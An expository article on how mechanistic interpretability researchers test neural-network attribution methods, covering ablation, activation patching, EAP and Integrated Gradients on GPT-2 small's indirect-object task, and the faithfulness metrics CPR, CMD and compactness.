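# Comparing attribution methods for neural networks: which ones find the units that matter

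## What attribution methods score, and why the scores need testing

Attribution methods are techniques for finding out which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. Each method gives every part a number, called its attribution score, and sorting the parts by score gives a ranking. The methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms people can understand. Researchers use them because modern networks have far too many parts to examine one at a time. Two methods can rank the same parts of the same model quite differently, so researchers have to test which ranking identifies the parts that produce the behaviour.

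The field's favourite test case is a task called indirect object identification. In the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", the next word should be "John", the indirect object, who receives the drink. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* and worked out how GPT-2 small performs it. GPT-2 small is a 2019 language model, tiny by current standards, which makes it practical for researchers to analyse by hand. A logit is the raw score a model gives each possible next word before it converts the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured the model's performance by the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. Across 100,000 such sentences, the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

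The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", but changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes the right answer "John". The original sentence is the clean input and the changed one is the corrupted input. Because the two are otherwise identical, any part of the network that behaves differently on them must be responding, directly or indirectly, to who gave the drink. By design, the pair reveals nothing else. For example, Nanda notes in *Attribution Patching* that it cannot show how the model recognises that a name should come next, since both sentences call for one. Nanda also prefers to use each pair in both directions, because GPT-2 small favours the more common name "John" by about one logit whatever the sentence, roughly a third of the whole effect. Averaging over the two directions cancels this bias.

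Other corrupted inputs are possible. Wang and colleagues also used sentences with three unrelated names, which leave no single plausible recipient. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the paper behind the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, warn that the corrupted input largely defines the task. If the corruption puts in a random name, the task becomes preferring the right name to a random one, which is different from simply producing the right name. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, see this as the approach's weak spot, because different corruptions of one task can lead to systematically different sets of important parts.

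### Units and bases

Researchers choose what counts as a part of the network. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. The heads move information from one word's position to another's, and the MLP blocks transform the information at each position separately. All of them read from and write to a shared channel, the residual stream, so every later part can use the output of any head or block. A link between one part's output and a later part's input is called an edge, and GPT-2 small has about 32,000 of them. The number is so large partly because each head has three separate inputs: two that together determine which positions it reads from and one that determines what it copies from them (Khadka, 2026, *MechRL*).

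Each MLP block can be divided further into thousands of neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so some researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the neurons' activity as a longer list of features, hoping that each feature will correspond to one concept.

A unit is any part of a network that a researcher can score and switch off. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) calls the kind of unit chosen for a study its basis. Researchers cannot directly compare results in different bases. Twenty attention heads are 14% of the heads in GPT-2 small, while twenty edges are less than 0.1% of its edges. Researchers may also count a head once or separately at every word position, which changes the totals.

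### Correlation and cause

The way to look for important units that takes the least compute is to measure which ones are most active. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), treats this only as a first-pass screen, because a unit can be highly active and still make no difference, for instance when a later layer cancels its output.

Wang and colleagues found a few heads near the end of GPT-2 small, which they called name movers, that attend to the indirect object and copy its name towards the output. They also found two heads that attend to names in the same way but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Anyone who recorded only where heads attend would group both kinds together. When the researchers replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a three-name sentence, the logit difference dropped sharply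 for the name movers and rose for the other two heads.

A unit correlates with a behaviour if its activity varies with the behaviour, and it causes the behaviour if changing the unit changes the behaviour. Telling correlation from causation requires intervening on the unit.

The standard intervention is ablation, which means overwriting a unit's value while the network runs, letting everything downstream recompute, and measuring how the output changes. Wang and colleagues replaced each unit's value with its mean over three-name sentences built on the same template. They chose the mean over the more obvious value, zero, because zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on a unit's average output as a constant and removing it causes damage unrelated to names. The mean removes whatever varies between those sentences, such as which name a head is passing along, and keeps what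 stays fixed, such as the fact that it is passing along a name.

The remaining option, called activation patching, is to replace the unit's value with the one it takes on the corrupted input. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) prefer this method in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that zeros and means can push a network far from any state it would reach by itself, whereas a value from the corrupted run is one the unit actually takes. Mueller and colleagues chose activation patching for their benchmark for much the same reason.

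The argument is sensible but not decisive. A network running partly on one sentence's values and partly on another's is not in a natural state either. Conmy and colleagues also found a counterexample when they tested their search method on two toy transformers compiled from known programs, where the right answer was known. The search recovered the right parts perfectly with zeros but did badly with corrupted-run values.

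A circuit is a chosen subset of units that is left intact while everything else is ablated. For indirect object identification, Wang and colleagues assembled a circuit of 26 heads by hand, and it reproduces 87% of the full model's logit difference. For that figure, they ablated only the other heads and left the MLP blocks running. When they ablated every MLP block after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. Circuits can be much sparser. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17, the automatic search by Conmy and colleagues kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

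A researcher can also do the swap in reverse, running the corrupted sentence and restoring one unit's clean value. If the model answers "John" again, that one value was enough to distinguish the clean sentence from the corrupted one. Nanda regards this as much stronger evidence than finding that ablating the unit harms performance.

### The cost of testing directly

Ablating every unit could replace attribution scores, but it takes a lot of compute when there are many units. Each test takes one forward pass, a complete run of the network from input to output. This is manageable for the 156 heads and blocks of GPT-2 small. It is much harder for the edges, because the 32,000 passes have to be repeated over enough sentence pairs to average out the noise. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) left exhaustive patching out of both comparisons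 they ran on that model because they judged that it would take too much compute.

Testing every neuron separately is infeasible in larger models. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) considers Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2022, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Counting each neuron once per token position gives 2.7 billion neurons to test, each requiring its own pass through the model.

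Testing every unit individually would still miss something, because units can stand in for one another. Wang and colleagues expected the behaviour to collapse when they ablated all the name movers in GPT-2 small at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over, and the researchers identified eight of them, which they called backup name movers. Based on that ablation alone, the name movers would seem hardly to matter, although they do most of the copying in the intact network.

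In the extreme case, a network has two identical sub-circuits, either of which is enough to produce the behaviour. Ablating either one alone leaves the behaviour unchanged, so every unit in both gets a score of zero. Only ablating both together shows that the behaviour depends on them.

A researcher would have to test every subset of units to catch every interaction of this kind, and n units have 2ⁿ subsets, as Arora and colleagues note. Testing the 144 heads alone would take about 2 × 10⁴³ forward passes.

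Sampling subsets can miss flaws in a circuit. Wang and colleagues tested their 26-head circuit by ablating the same heads in the circuit and in the full model, then checking whether the two degraded similarly. They did when the heads were chosen at random or were all of one type. But a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal left the two up to 3.09 logits apart, nearly the size of the original effect. The circuit is therefore incomplete, even though it is sufficient for most of the behaviour.

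One compromise is to search greedily. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), a method from Conmy and colleagues, starts at the output and works backwards, testing one edge at a time and permanently deleting any whose removal changes the output by less than a set threshold. This avoids testing every subset of edges, though the order of the tests can affect the result. ACDC is still slow, because it needed 11,918 forward passes to find a circuit for indirect object identification in Khadka's experiments, and it has to start over for each new behaviour.

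### Estimates in place of tests

Attribution methods estimate the effect of each intervention without carrying it out. The version Nanda describes scores every unit at once using two forward passes and one backward pass (the computation that training uses to obtain gradients). GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, has 1,200 heads. Patching each of them at every position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes, and Nanda estimates that attribution reduces the computation about 30,000-fold.

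The methods differ in how they make the estimate. Gradient methods measure how steeply the output changes with each unit at a single point and extrapolate from that slope. Path-integral methods, of which Integrated Gradients is the best known, average the slope along a path from a baseline to the actual input. Policy-gradient methods sample whole outputs, reward the good ones, and estimate how the expected reward would change with each unit, which suits behaviours that a single next word cannot capture. Mask-learning methods train a keep-or-ablate weight for every unit by repeatedly running the partly ablated network.

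Estimates that take little compute are often wrong. Syed and colleagues compared gradient estimates with true patching effects, edge by edge, in a small model that completes documentation for computer code. The estimates were only weakly related to the true effects (R² = 0.27, so a linear fit explains about a quarter of the variation), and on average they made an edge look about twice as important as it was. Yet when the researchers ranked edges by these scores, the ranking recovered circuits that people had found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. A score that measures a unit's effect poorly can apparently still rank units usefully. This evidence is encouraging but not conclusive, because the hand-found circuits also contain errors.

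Missing a unit that matters is the more worrying mistake. Kramár and colleagues traced many of these misses to two causes. The network's response to a unit may be locally flat, so a small nudge doesn't change the output even though fully replacing the unit's value would change it a lot. Or a unit may affect the output by two routes that nearly cancel, so a slight error in estimating one of them can bring the score close to zero.

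False positives do less harm than missed units, because a researcher can ablate the top-ranked units and discard those that don't matter, but hardly anyone checks the bottom of the list. Khadka has some evidence that lower-ranked edges can matter. A program trained to prune circuits started from a gradient-based shortlist, and 30 to 50% of the edges in its circuits would have been left out of a circuit of the same size taken straight from the ranking. Deleting those edges made the circuit match the full model less closely on nine out of ten behaviours.

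A ranking needs a test that does not depend on the scores. The test is to keep the top-ranked units, ablate the rest, and check both whether the behaviour survives and how few units are needed to preserve it. Both checks are necessary because keeping the whole network always preserves the behaviour, while a single head is always a small set, even if it fails to preserve the behaviour.

Khadka's comparison on GPT-2 small shows that two methods can need very different numbers of edges to reach the same faithfulness. The target was 0.9, on a scale where 0 is the network with every edge ablated and 1 is the full model. For indirect object identification, ACDC needed 211 edges, while a circuit built from the scores of EAP-IG, a version of Integrated Gradients for edges, needed 1,000. For completing a year with a larger number, ACDC needed 84 edges and EAP-IG needed 100.

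## How faithfulness and subset size are measured

Khadka's comparison held faithfulness fixed and counted edges. A researcher could also fix the number of edges and compare faithfulness, or measure faithfulness at every circuit size and compare the curves. All three approaches depend on how faithfulness is defined, and researchers use several definitions that can give different results for the same circuit.

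### Faithfulness at one circuit size

The usual definition starts from the logit difference. A researcher keeps the k top-ranked units, gives every other unit its value from the corrupted input, and records the average logit difference, d(k). With no units kept, the network behaves as it does on the corrupted input, which gives d(0). With all n units kept, it is the intact model, which gives d(n). Normalised faithfulness is the share of the distance between those two values that the circuit covers:

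faithfulness(k) = (d(k) − d(0)) / (d(n) − d(0))

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports GPT-2 small's average scores on corrupted and clean inputs for several tasks. These scores correspond to a faithfulness of 0 and 1. For indirect object identification, the average logit difference was 0.03 on corrupted sentences and 3.80 on clean ones. A circuit with a logit difference of 3.20 would therefore have a faithfulness of (3.20 − 0.03) / (3.80 − 0.03), or 0.84.

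A faithfulness of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the corrupted input, but what that means depends on the task. In these name sentences, the corruption replaces the repeated name with a third one, which leaves the model with almost no preference, so 0 means indifference. Another task measures gender bias with openings such as "The nurse said that", where the logit difference is between the stereotyped pronoun and the other one. The corrupted version names a man instead of a nurse, which makes the model strongly prefer the other pronoun. The logit difference averaged 0.88 on clean inputs and −3.22 on corrupted ones. A circuit with no preference between "he" and "she" would therefore score 3.22 / 4.10, or 0.79, and someone who saw only that score might think the circuit had kept most of the bias.

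Khadka uses a different definition, which covers the model's whole next-word prediction and not just two candidate words. It relies on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is 0 when they are identical:

faithfulness = 1 − KL / KL_cut

Here KL is the divergence between the circuit's prediction and the full model's, and KL_cut is the same divergence with every edge cut. If KL_cut is 2.0 and KL is 0.2, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9.

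Faithfulness scores based on logit difference and KL divergence can differ in two situations. A circuit might match the full model's logit difference between "John" and "Mary" but give most of its probability to "the", so its faithfulness is perfect by logit difference and poor by KL divergence. Or a circuit might favor "John" over "Mary" by a larger margin than the full model does, which puts its logit-difference faithfulness above 1. The KL score can't exceed 1, because KL divergence is never negative and any departure from the full model's prediction lowers the score.

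### Averaging over prompts

Researchers can average the faithfulness ratios of individual prompts or add up the changes across prompts before dividing, and the two methods sometimes give very different results. Suppose that moving from the corrupted to the clean input changes the full model's logit difference by 4.00 on one pair of sentences and 0.02 on another, while the circuit's changes are 3.80 and 0.30. The circuit is off by about the same amount on both pairs, but its faithfulness is 0.95 on the first and 15 on the second, so the average of the two ratios is almost 8. Adding up the changes before dividing gives 4.10 / 4.02, or 1.02.

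In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found that this happens with real prompts. They built a separate circuit for each of a set of subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small and measured unfaithfulness, the absolute distance between faithfulness and 1. Most circuits had low unfaithfulness, but one had a value of about 20. For the same prompt, the value was 0.27 with only 31 edges and around 80 at some larger sizes. The extreme values came mostly from prompts on which the full model's own change was close to zero. When the researchers compared raw outputs without the division, those prompts tended to have smaller errors than the rest.

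Wu and colleagues therefore recommend summing across prompts before dividing, as Hanna and colleagues did. The formula that Arora and colleagues print for the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark instead averages the ratios, which exposes it to the small-denominator problem. However, summing first gives little weight to prompts on which the model has only a weak preference, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that an aggregate score can hide failures on individual inputs.

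Summing over inputs doesn't help a researcher who wants to explain the answer to one question. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) measured normalised faithfulness on single multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and got values of 2.15 and −1.57 for circuits of 5,000 edges. The paper therefore takes the distance between normalised faithfulness and 1, caps that distance at 1, and subtracts the result from 1. A circuit then scores 1 if it matches the model and 0 if its error is at least as large as the gap between the model's outputs on clean and corrupted inputs. Both circuits above score 0. The capped score is much steadier, but it no longer shows whether a circuit overshot the model or failed to do the task.

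### Scoring a whole ranking

A ranking yields a circuit at every size, so judging it at only one size is arbitrary. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness at ten sizes: 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100% of the units. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so its circuits range from 32 edges to all of them. If the units are heads and blocks instead of edges, there are only 157, counting the input as one, and the three smallest sizes round down to zero units.

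The benchmark's main score, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the area under the curve of faithfulness against the proportion of units kept. The trapezoidal rule gives this area by multiplying the width of each interval between neighbouring grid sizes by the average faithfulness at its two ends, then adding the results. A circuit that matched the model at every size would score 0.999, because the grid starts at 0.1%.

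The second score is the circuit–model distance (CMD), the area between the faithfulness curve and a horizontal line at 1. Faithfulness above or below 1 increases CMD, so the best value is 0. If faithfulness never exceeds 1, CMD equals 0.999 minus CPR and adds no information.

Two hypothetical methods illustrate how subset size affects CPR. Method A has a faithfulness of 0 below 1% of the units and 1 at 1% and above. Method B stays at 0 up to 10% and reaches 1 at 20%. For method A, the interval from 0.5 to 1% adds 0.0025, half its width, and everything above it adds 0.99, for a CPR of about 0.99. For method B, the interval from 10 to 20% adds 0.05 and the rest adds 0.80, for a CPR of 0.85. To reach a faithfulness of 1 on the edges of GPT-2 small, method B needs about 6,500 edges, 20 times as many as method A's 325, but its CPR is only 0.14 lower.

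Large subsets contribute most of CPR because the area is calculated on a linear scale, while the grid sizes are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic one. Sizes up to 10% of the units make up a tenth of the area, and the interval from 50 to 100% makes up half. Hanna and colleagues were looking for circuits with 1 to 2% of a model's edges, but all the grid sizes up to 2% together account for less than 2% of CPR.

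Arora and colleagues point out that even a random ranking scores about 0.25. Its faithfulness is about 0 at half the units and necessarily 1 at all of them, so the trapezoidal rule gives the interval between them an area of 0.5 × 0.5. For methods that don't overshoot, the useful part of the scale is therefore from about 0.25 to 1.

Arora and colleagues propose a score called compactness, which rewards small circuits. It replaces faithfulness with the correct-answer rate, the share of sentence pairs on which the circuit gives the clean input's answer a higher logit than the corrupted input's answer. It also replaces the linear area with a logarithmic one, so that every doubling of circuit size counts equally. To compute this area, it weights each interval by the difference between the logarithms of its end sizes, then divides by the whole logarithmic range.

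Suppose the correct-answer rates of methods A and B follow their faithfulness curves, rising from 0 to 1. The range of subset sizes from 0.1 to 100% covers three powers of ten. Method A gets full credit for the two from 1 to 100% and half credit for the doubling from 0.5 to 1%, so its score is (2 + 0.15) / 3, or 0.72. Method B gets half credit for the doubling from 10 to 20% and full credit above 20%, so its score is (0.15 + 0.70) / 3, or 0.28. The random ranking's score drops to 0.05.

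Compactness also has a weakness, because it depends on where the grid begins. If the smallest circuit had been 1% of the units, method A would have scored 1 and method B 0.42, but their CPRs would have barely changed. The correct-answer rate is also coarse, since it counts a logit difference of 0.01 as a full success and one of −0.01 as a full failure. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that logit differences can register partial effects too small to change the answer.

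The correct-answer rate does not measure how often the circuit agrees with the model. If the model is right on 80% of prompts and the circuit is right on all of them, the circuit scores 100% even though it disagrees with the model on 20% of prompts. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) instead scores the circuit against the model's choice, so the circuit must also reproduce the model's mistakes to get a perfect score.

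### Faithfulness above 1

The formula for normalised faithfulness allows a circuit to do the task better than the full model. For example, two heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the name they attend to. Suppose the right answer is "John" on the clean sentence and "Mary" on the corrupted one. If a circuit leaves those two heads out, they take their values from the corrupted sentence, where they lower "Mary", while the rest of the circuit raises "John". The gap between the two names' logits can then be wider than in the full model.

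Logit differences have no upper limit, so faithfulness computed from them has none either. Probability differences, which Hanna and colleagues used for tasks with several right answers, cannot exceed 1, so faithfulness is also limited, though it can still exceed 1. On their year-completion task, GPT-2 small's probability difference was 0.81 on clean inputs and −0.46 on corrupted ones, so faithfulness could not exceed 1.15. On a task where the model has to name a category, as in "diamonds, and other", the values were 0.21 and −0.07, so the limit was 3.8.

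In an area score, faithfulness above 1 at some subset sizes can offset low faithfulness at others. A hypothetical method C has a faithfulness of 0 up to 10% of the units, 3 at 20% and 50%, and 1 at 100%. Its CPR is 0.15 + 0.90 + 1.00, or 2.05, twice that of method A, although method A matches the model with a twentieth of the units that method C needs to score above 0. The table assumes that the correct-answer rate is 0 where faithfulness is 0 and 1 where faithfulness is 1 or more.

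| Imaginary method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) | Compactness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: faithful from 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.72 |
| B: faithful from 20% | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| C: overshoots from 20% | 2.05 | 1.35 | 0.28 |
| Random ranking | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

Method C is more plausible than it looks. Arora and colleagues' own entry, which tops the benchmark's leaderboard, has an average CPR of 5.6, which is possible only if its circuits overshoot the model by a wide margin.

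Whether overshoot is a fault depends on what the circuit is for. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition that used the benchmark, suggests CPR for finding the parts that make a model good at a task and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including unwanted behaviour. A circuit of the first kind should leave out units that work against the right answer, while one of the second kind has to include them.

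The two aims also require different rankings. Ranking units by signed score puts the helpful ones first and the harmful ones last, which favours CPR, while ranking by absolute score puts strong units first whether they help or harm. Hanna and colleagues chose absolute scores for this reason, knowing that signed scores would have produced better-performing circuits.

CMD isn't a clean test of the second aim either. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) notes that a method can get a bad CMD because it correctly gives a harmful unit a large absolute score. That unit then enters the circuit early, perhaps before the helpful units that outweigh it in the full model, and faithfulness at small sizes falls.

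### Sufficiency, necessity, specificity and minimality

Every score described so far tests sufficiency, meaning whether the kept units can produce the behaviour when all the others are ablated. Sufficiency is only one thing people mean when they call a set of units responsible for a behaviour.

To test necessity, the researcher ablates the circuit, leaves the rest of the network running, and checks that the behaviour disappears. If a network has two identical sub-circuits that each produce the behaviour, either one is sufficient but neither is necessary. A necessary set may also be far from sufficient. In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that the edge from the input to the first MLP block is essential for high faithfulness on verb agreement. That edge might well pass a necessity test, even though it explains almost none of the behaviour by itself.

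Wu and Barez ran necessity tests on circuits that came from several methods and differed clearly in sufficiency. In every case, the network left after removing the circuit scored close to randomly chosen edges. The test confirmed that all the circuits contained something important, but it did not separate the good methods from the bad ones.

A specificity test compares the circuit with a random subset of the same size, to check that the choice of units matters and not just their number. Khadka applied this test and a necessity test to seven behaviours that the circuit-pruning program had not been trained on. Random subsets scored 0.00 on all seven, and removing the circuit left a score within 0.05 of zero. These are good results, but it is easy to outscore random subsets this small. The circuits had between 480 and 1,175 of about 32,000 edges, and a random few per cent of a network's edges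 will rarely form an unbroken route from input to output.

Comparing with random circuits is more informative when the circuits are large. On MMLU astronomy questions in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, Wu and Barez found that circuits built from EAP-IG scores for a single question did no better than random ones until they had about 100,000 edges, a quarter of the model's total. Without a random curve for comparison, a steady rise over that range might look like evidence that the scores were picking out useful edges.

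A circuit is minimal if it contains nothing superfluous. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four versions of this requirement, which differ greatly in strength. The weakest requires only that at least one unit be indispensable. Local minimality requires that removing any single unit break the circuit, and subset-minimality requires that removing any group of units break it. The strongest version requires that no smaller circuit exist anywhere in the network.

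One toy example is a network with six units and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The network's output is 1 when an odd number of units are 1. Unit 1 copies x₂. Units 2 and 3 both copy x₁. Units 4 and 5 are both 1 when exactly one input is 1, and unit 6 is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the output always equals x₂.

Units 1, 2 and 3 form a sufficient circuit, and removing any one of them breaks it. Removing units 2 and 3 together does no harm, because they only cancel each other, so unit 1 is sufficient alone. Units 2 and 4 also form a sufficient circuit, and removing either or both breaks it. A search that deletes units one at a time could therefore stop at three units or at two, without revealing that one is enough.

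Guaranteeing even local minimality takes a lot of computation. Hadad and colleagues show that a search that repeatedly rechecks the remaining units until no single one can be removed may need a number of tests proportional to the square of the number of units. For the edges of GPT-2 small, that is on the order of a billion tests. People who call a circuit minimal usually mean something weaker, such as that it is the smallest circuit one method found above some faithfulness threshold.

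CPR and compactness compare rankings with one another, not with the best possible circuit, so they do not test minimality. *Greedy PIG* (Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues, 2023), a paper on attribution to inputs such as image pixels, defines quality at size k as the performance of the top k features divided by that of the best subset of size k. This is the right comparison in principle, but finding the best subset means searching every subset of that size.

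A low faithfulness score alone could mean either that the ranking is poor or that no small circuit exists. In the Llama model, a poor ranking explained at least part of the low score. Wu and Barez built more circuits from paraphrases of each question and kept the one that best reproduced the original answer. On average, these circuits recovered roughly 60% of the model's behaviour on a question with about 5,000 edges. Circuits based on EAP-IG's scores for the question alone had needed 100,000 edges just to beat chance.

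### Why overlap with a known circuit is not enough

Researchers could avoid most of these difficulties if they already knew which units mattered. Early comparisons, including the one by Syed and colleagues, treated circuits that people had found by hand as the right answer and scored a method by how many of the same units it found. Hanna and colleagues tested whether this overlap predicted faithfulness.

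"Have Faith in Faithfulness" scored the edges of GPT-2 small in three ways: by activation patching, by edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates each effect from a single gradient, and by EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). Its six tasks covered indirect objects, gender bias, years, categories, the countries of capital cities, and subject-verb agreement, with datasets of 190 to 2,000 examples. For each task and method, the paper measured the normalised faithfulness of circuits with 30 to 1,000 edges, or up to 2,000 if none of those was faithful.

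EAP and EAP-IG were about equal on two tasks. On indirect objects, both levelled off at a faithfulness of around 0.6, while activation patching soon passed 0.8. On the other four tasks, EAP-IG's circuits were more faithful, by about 0.1 for small circuits on years and by at least 0.2 at every size on capitals. The widest gap was on verb agreement, where EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP had ranked the edge from the input to the first MLP block too low. Many of the heads it selected also had no incoming edges in the circuit, so they received nothing from the clean sentence and the researchers pruned them. This removed everything from the 100-edge and 200-edge circuits.

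Overlap did not reveal this. At about 250 edges and above, EAP's verb-agreement circuit overlapped more with the activation-patching circuit than EAP-IG's did, both in edges and in the heads and blocks they connect. EAP's full ranking also agreed better with activation patching's, and EAP-IG's agreed better only among roughly the top 50 edges. Most edges in a ranking hardly matter, so a method can order nearly all of them well and still miss the one that is essential to the circuit.

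A circuit can contain most of the heads in a circuit found by hand and still have low faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the heads in the hand-made circuit for indirect objects, and its faithfulness was 0%. The equivalent circuit for years, which also had to include the MLP blocks, reached 51%. A head counts as found if any one of its edges is in the circuit, even if the edges that carry the relevant information are missing.

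They also asked whether overlap between the circuits for two tasks shows that the model handles both in the same way. They added three variants of the existing tasks, took a circuit at least 85% faithful for each of the nine tasks, and ran every circuit on every other task. To measure overlap, they divided the number of heads and blocks that two circuits shared by the number that were in at least one of them.

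Overlap and cross-task faithfulness were strongly correlated, at 0.86. This overstates how well overlap predicts faithfulness, because much of the correlation comes from the easy cases, where two circuits share almost nothing or almost everything. The circuits for categories and capitals had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit had only 0.20 on categories. Overlap is the same in both directions, so no formula based on it could have predicted both results. A one-way measure, the share of one circuit's units that the other contains, captured some of the asymmetry but made other pairs of tasks look more alike than they were.

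## Gradients and Integrated Gradients

EAP and EAP-IG, which produced very different circuits for verb agreement, both multiply the change in a unit's value by a gradient. EAP computes the gradient only on the clean input, while EAP-IG averages it over several inputs between the corrupted and clean ones. EAP is the edge version of input times gradient (I×G), and EAP-IG is an edge version of Integrated Gradients (IG).

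### From ablation to a single gradient

Suppose a unit has the value h on the clean input and h′ on the corrupted one. Write m(h) for the model's output, such as a logit difference, when the unit has the value h and the rest of the network runs on the clean input. Ablating the unit changes the output by m(h) − m(h′). A first-order Taylor expansion estimates this change by replacing the curve m with its tangent at h:

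m(h′) ≈ m(h) + (h′ − h) · ∂m/∂h

Rearranging this gives the I×G score, an estimate of what the ablation would do:

m(h) − m(h′) ≈ (h − h′) · ∂m/∂h

The two forward passes give h and h′, and the backward pass gives ∂m/∂h. If the unit is an attention head, whose output is a list of numbers, the score is the sum of each number's change times its gradient. Arora and colleagues point out that attribution patching is a rediscovery of I×G under a new name.

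For an edge from part u to part v, the score is the change in u's output multiplied by the gradient with respect to v's input. This works because v's input is the sum of the outputs of earlier parts, so corrupting the edge changes that sum by exactly the change in u's output. The same gradient applies to every edge into v's input.

When a function is nonlinear, its slope at one point is a poor guide to how much its output changes between two points. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output changes by 1, but the slope at 2 is 0, so I×G gives x a score of 0.

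With some choices of output, the gradient is 0 for every unit at once. For example, a researcher might score edges by how much corrupting them changes the model's whole prediction, measured by KL divergence from the original prediction. On the clean input that divergence is 0, its minimum, so its gradient is also 0. Hanna and colleagues note that EAP therefore can't use KL divergence, although activation patching can.

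### Averaging the gradient along a path

IG, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced to fix this problem, takes the gradient everywhere on the straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x. The score of input i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here F is the model's output and α is the fraction of the path covered, so the integral is the average gradient along the line. In the ReLU example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the input's change of 2 gives a score of 1, equal to the change in the output.

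IG scores sum to F(x) − F(x′), the change in output between the baseline and the input. This property is called completeness, and it holds for any function that is smooth enough along the path. As α increases, all the inputs change together, and the chain rule gives the output's rate of change as the sum over i of (x_i − x′_i) · ∂F/∂x_i. Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives F(x) − F(x′), and integrating each term separately gives the IG score for that input. I×G scores are not guaranteed to sum to the change in output.

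In practice a program replaces the integral with a Riemann sum, which is the mean of the gradient at m evenly spaced points:

IG_i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) · (1/m) · Σ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

With five steps, the ReLU example has points at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the score is 0.8 instead of 1. If the points start at the baseline and stop one step short of the input, the score is 1.2. Completeness helps detect this error, because the scores should add up to the known change in output.

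With a single step, the result of IG depends on which end of the path the program uses to compute the gradient. If it uses the clean end, IG reduces to I×G. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that one-step EAP-IG, as they ran it on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, takes its gradient at the corrupted input, so it isn't the same as EAP.

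For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline. For circuits, the baseline is usually the corrupted input. Words can't be blended directly, so the method blends their token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words inside the model. In either case, an input equal to its baseline value scores 0, however steep the gradient, because the score includes the factor x_i − x′_i. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) describe a problem this causes in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions*. With a black baseline, the black pixels of a blackbird get no credit for the model's recognising it.

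In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) show that the exact effect of ablating one input also equals its change in value times its average gradient, averaged as that input moves and the others keep their actual values. IG averages the gradient as all the inputs move together. In a linear function the gradient is the same everywhere, so I×G, IG and ablation agree. They disagree when units interact, because one unit's gradient then depends on the values of other units.

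### OR and AND

Two functions of two units, a and b, show how this disagreement affects the search for a small circuit. Both units have a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. The function f = a + b − ab acts as a logical OR because it equals 1 when either unit is 1. The function f = ab acts as a logical AND because it equals 1 only when both are 1.

For OR, the gradient with respect to a is 1 − b. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both units equal α, so the gradient falls steadily from 1 to 0 and averages 0.5. For AND, the gradient with respect to a is b, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 and also averages 0.5. Each function is symmetric in a and b, so b gets the same score as a.

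I×G uses only the gradient at (1, 1), which is 0 for OR and 1 for AND. Ablation gives the same numbers. Setting a to 0 leaves OR at 1, because b is still 1, but lowers AND from 1 to 0.

| | OR: a + b − ab | AND: ab |
|---|---|---|
| IG score of each unit | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| I×G score of each unit | 0 | 1 |
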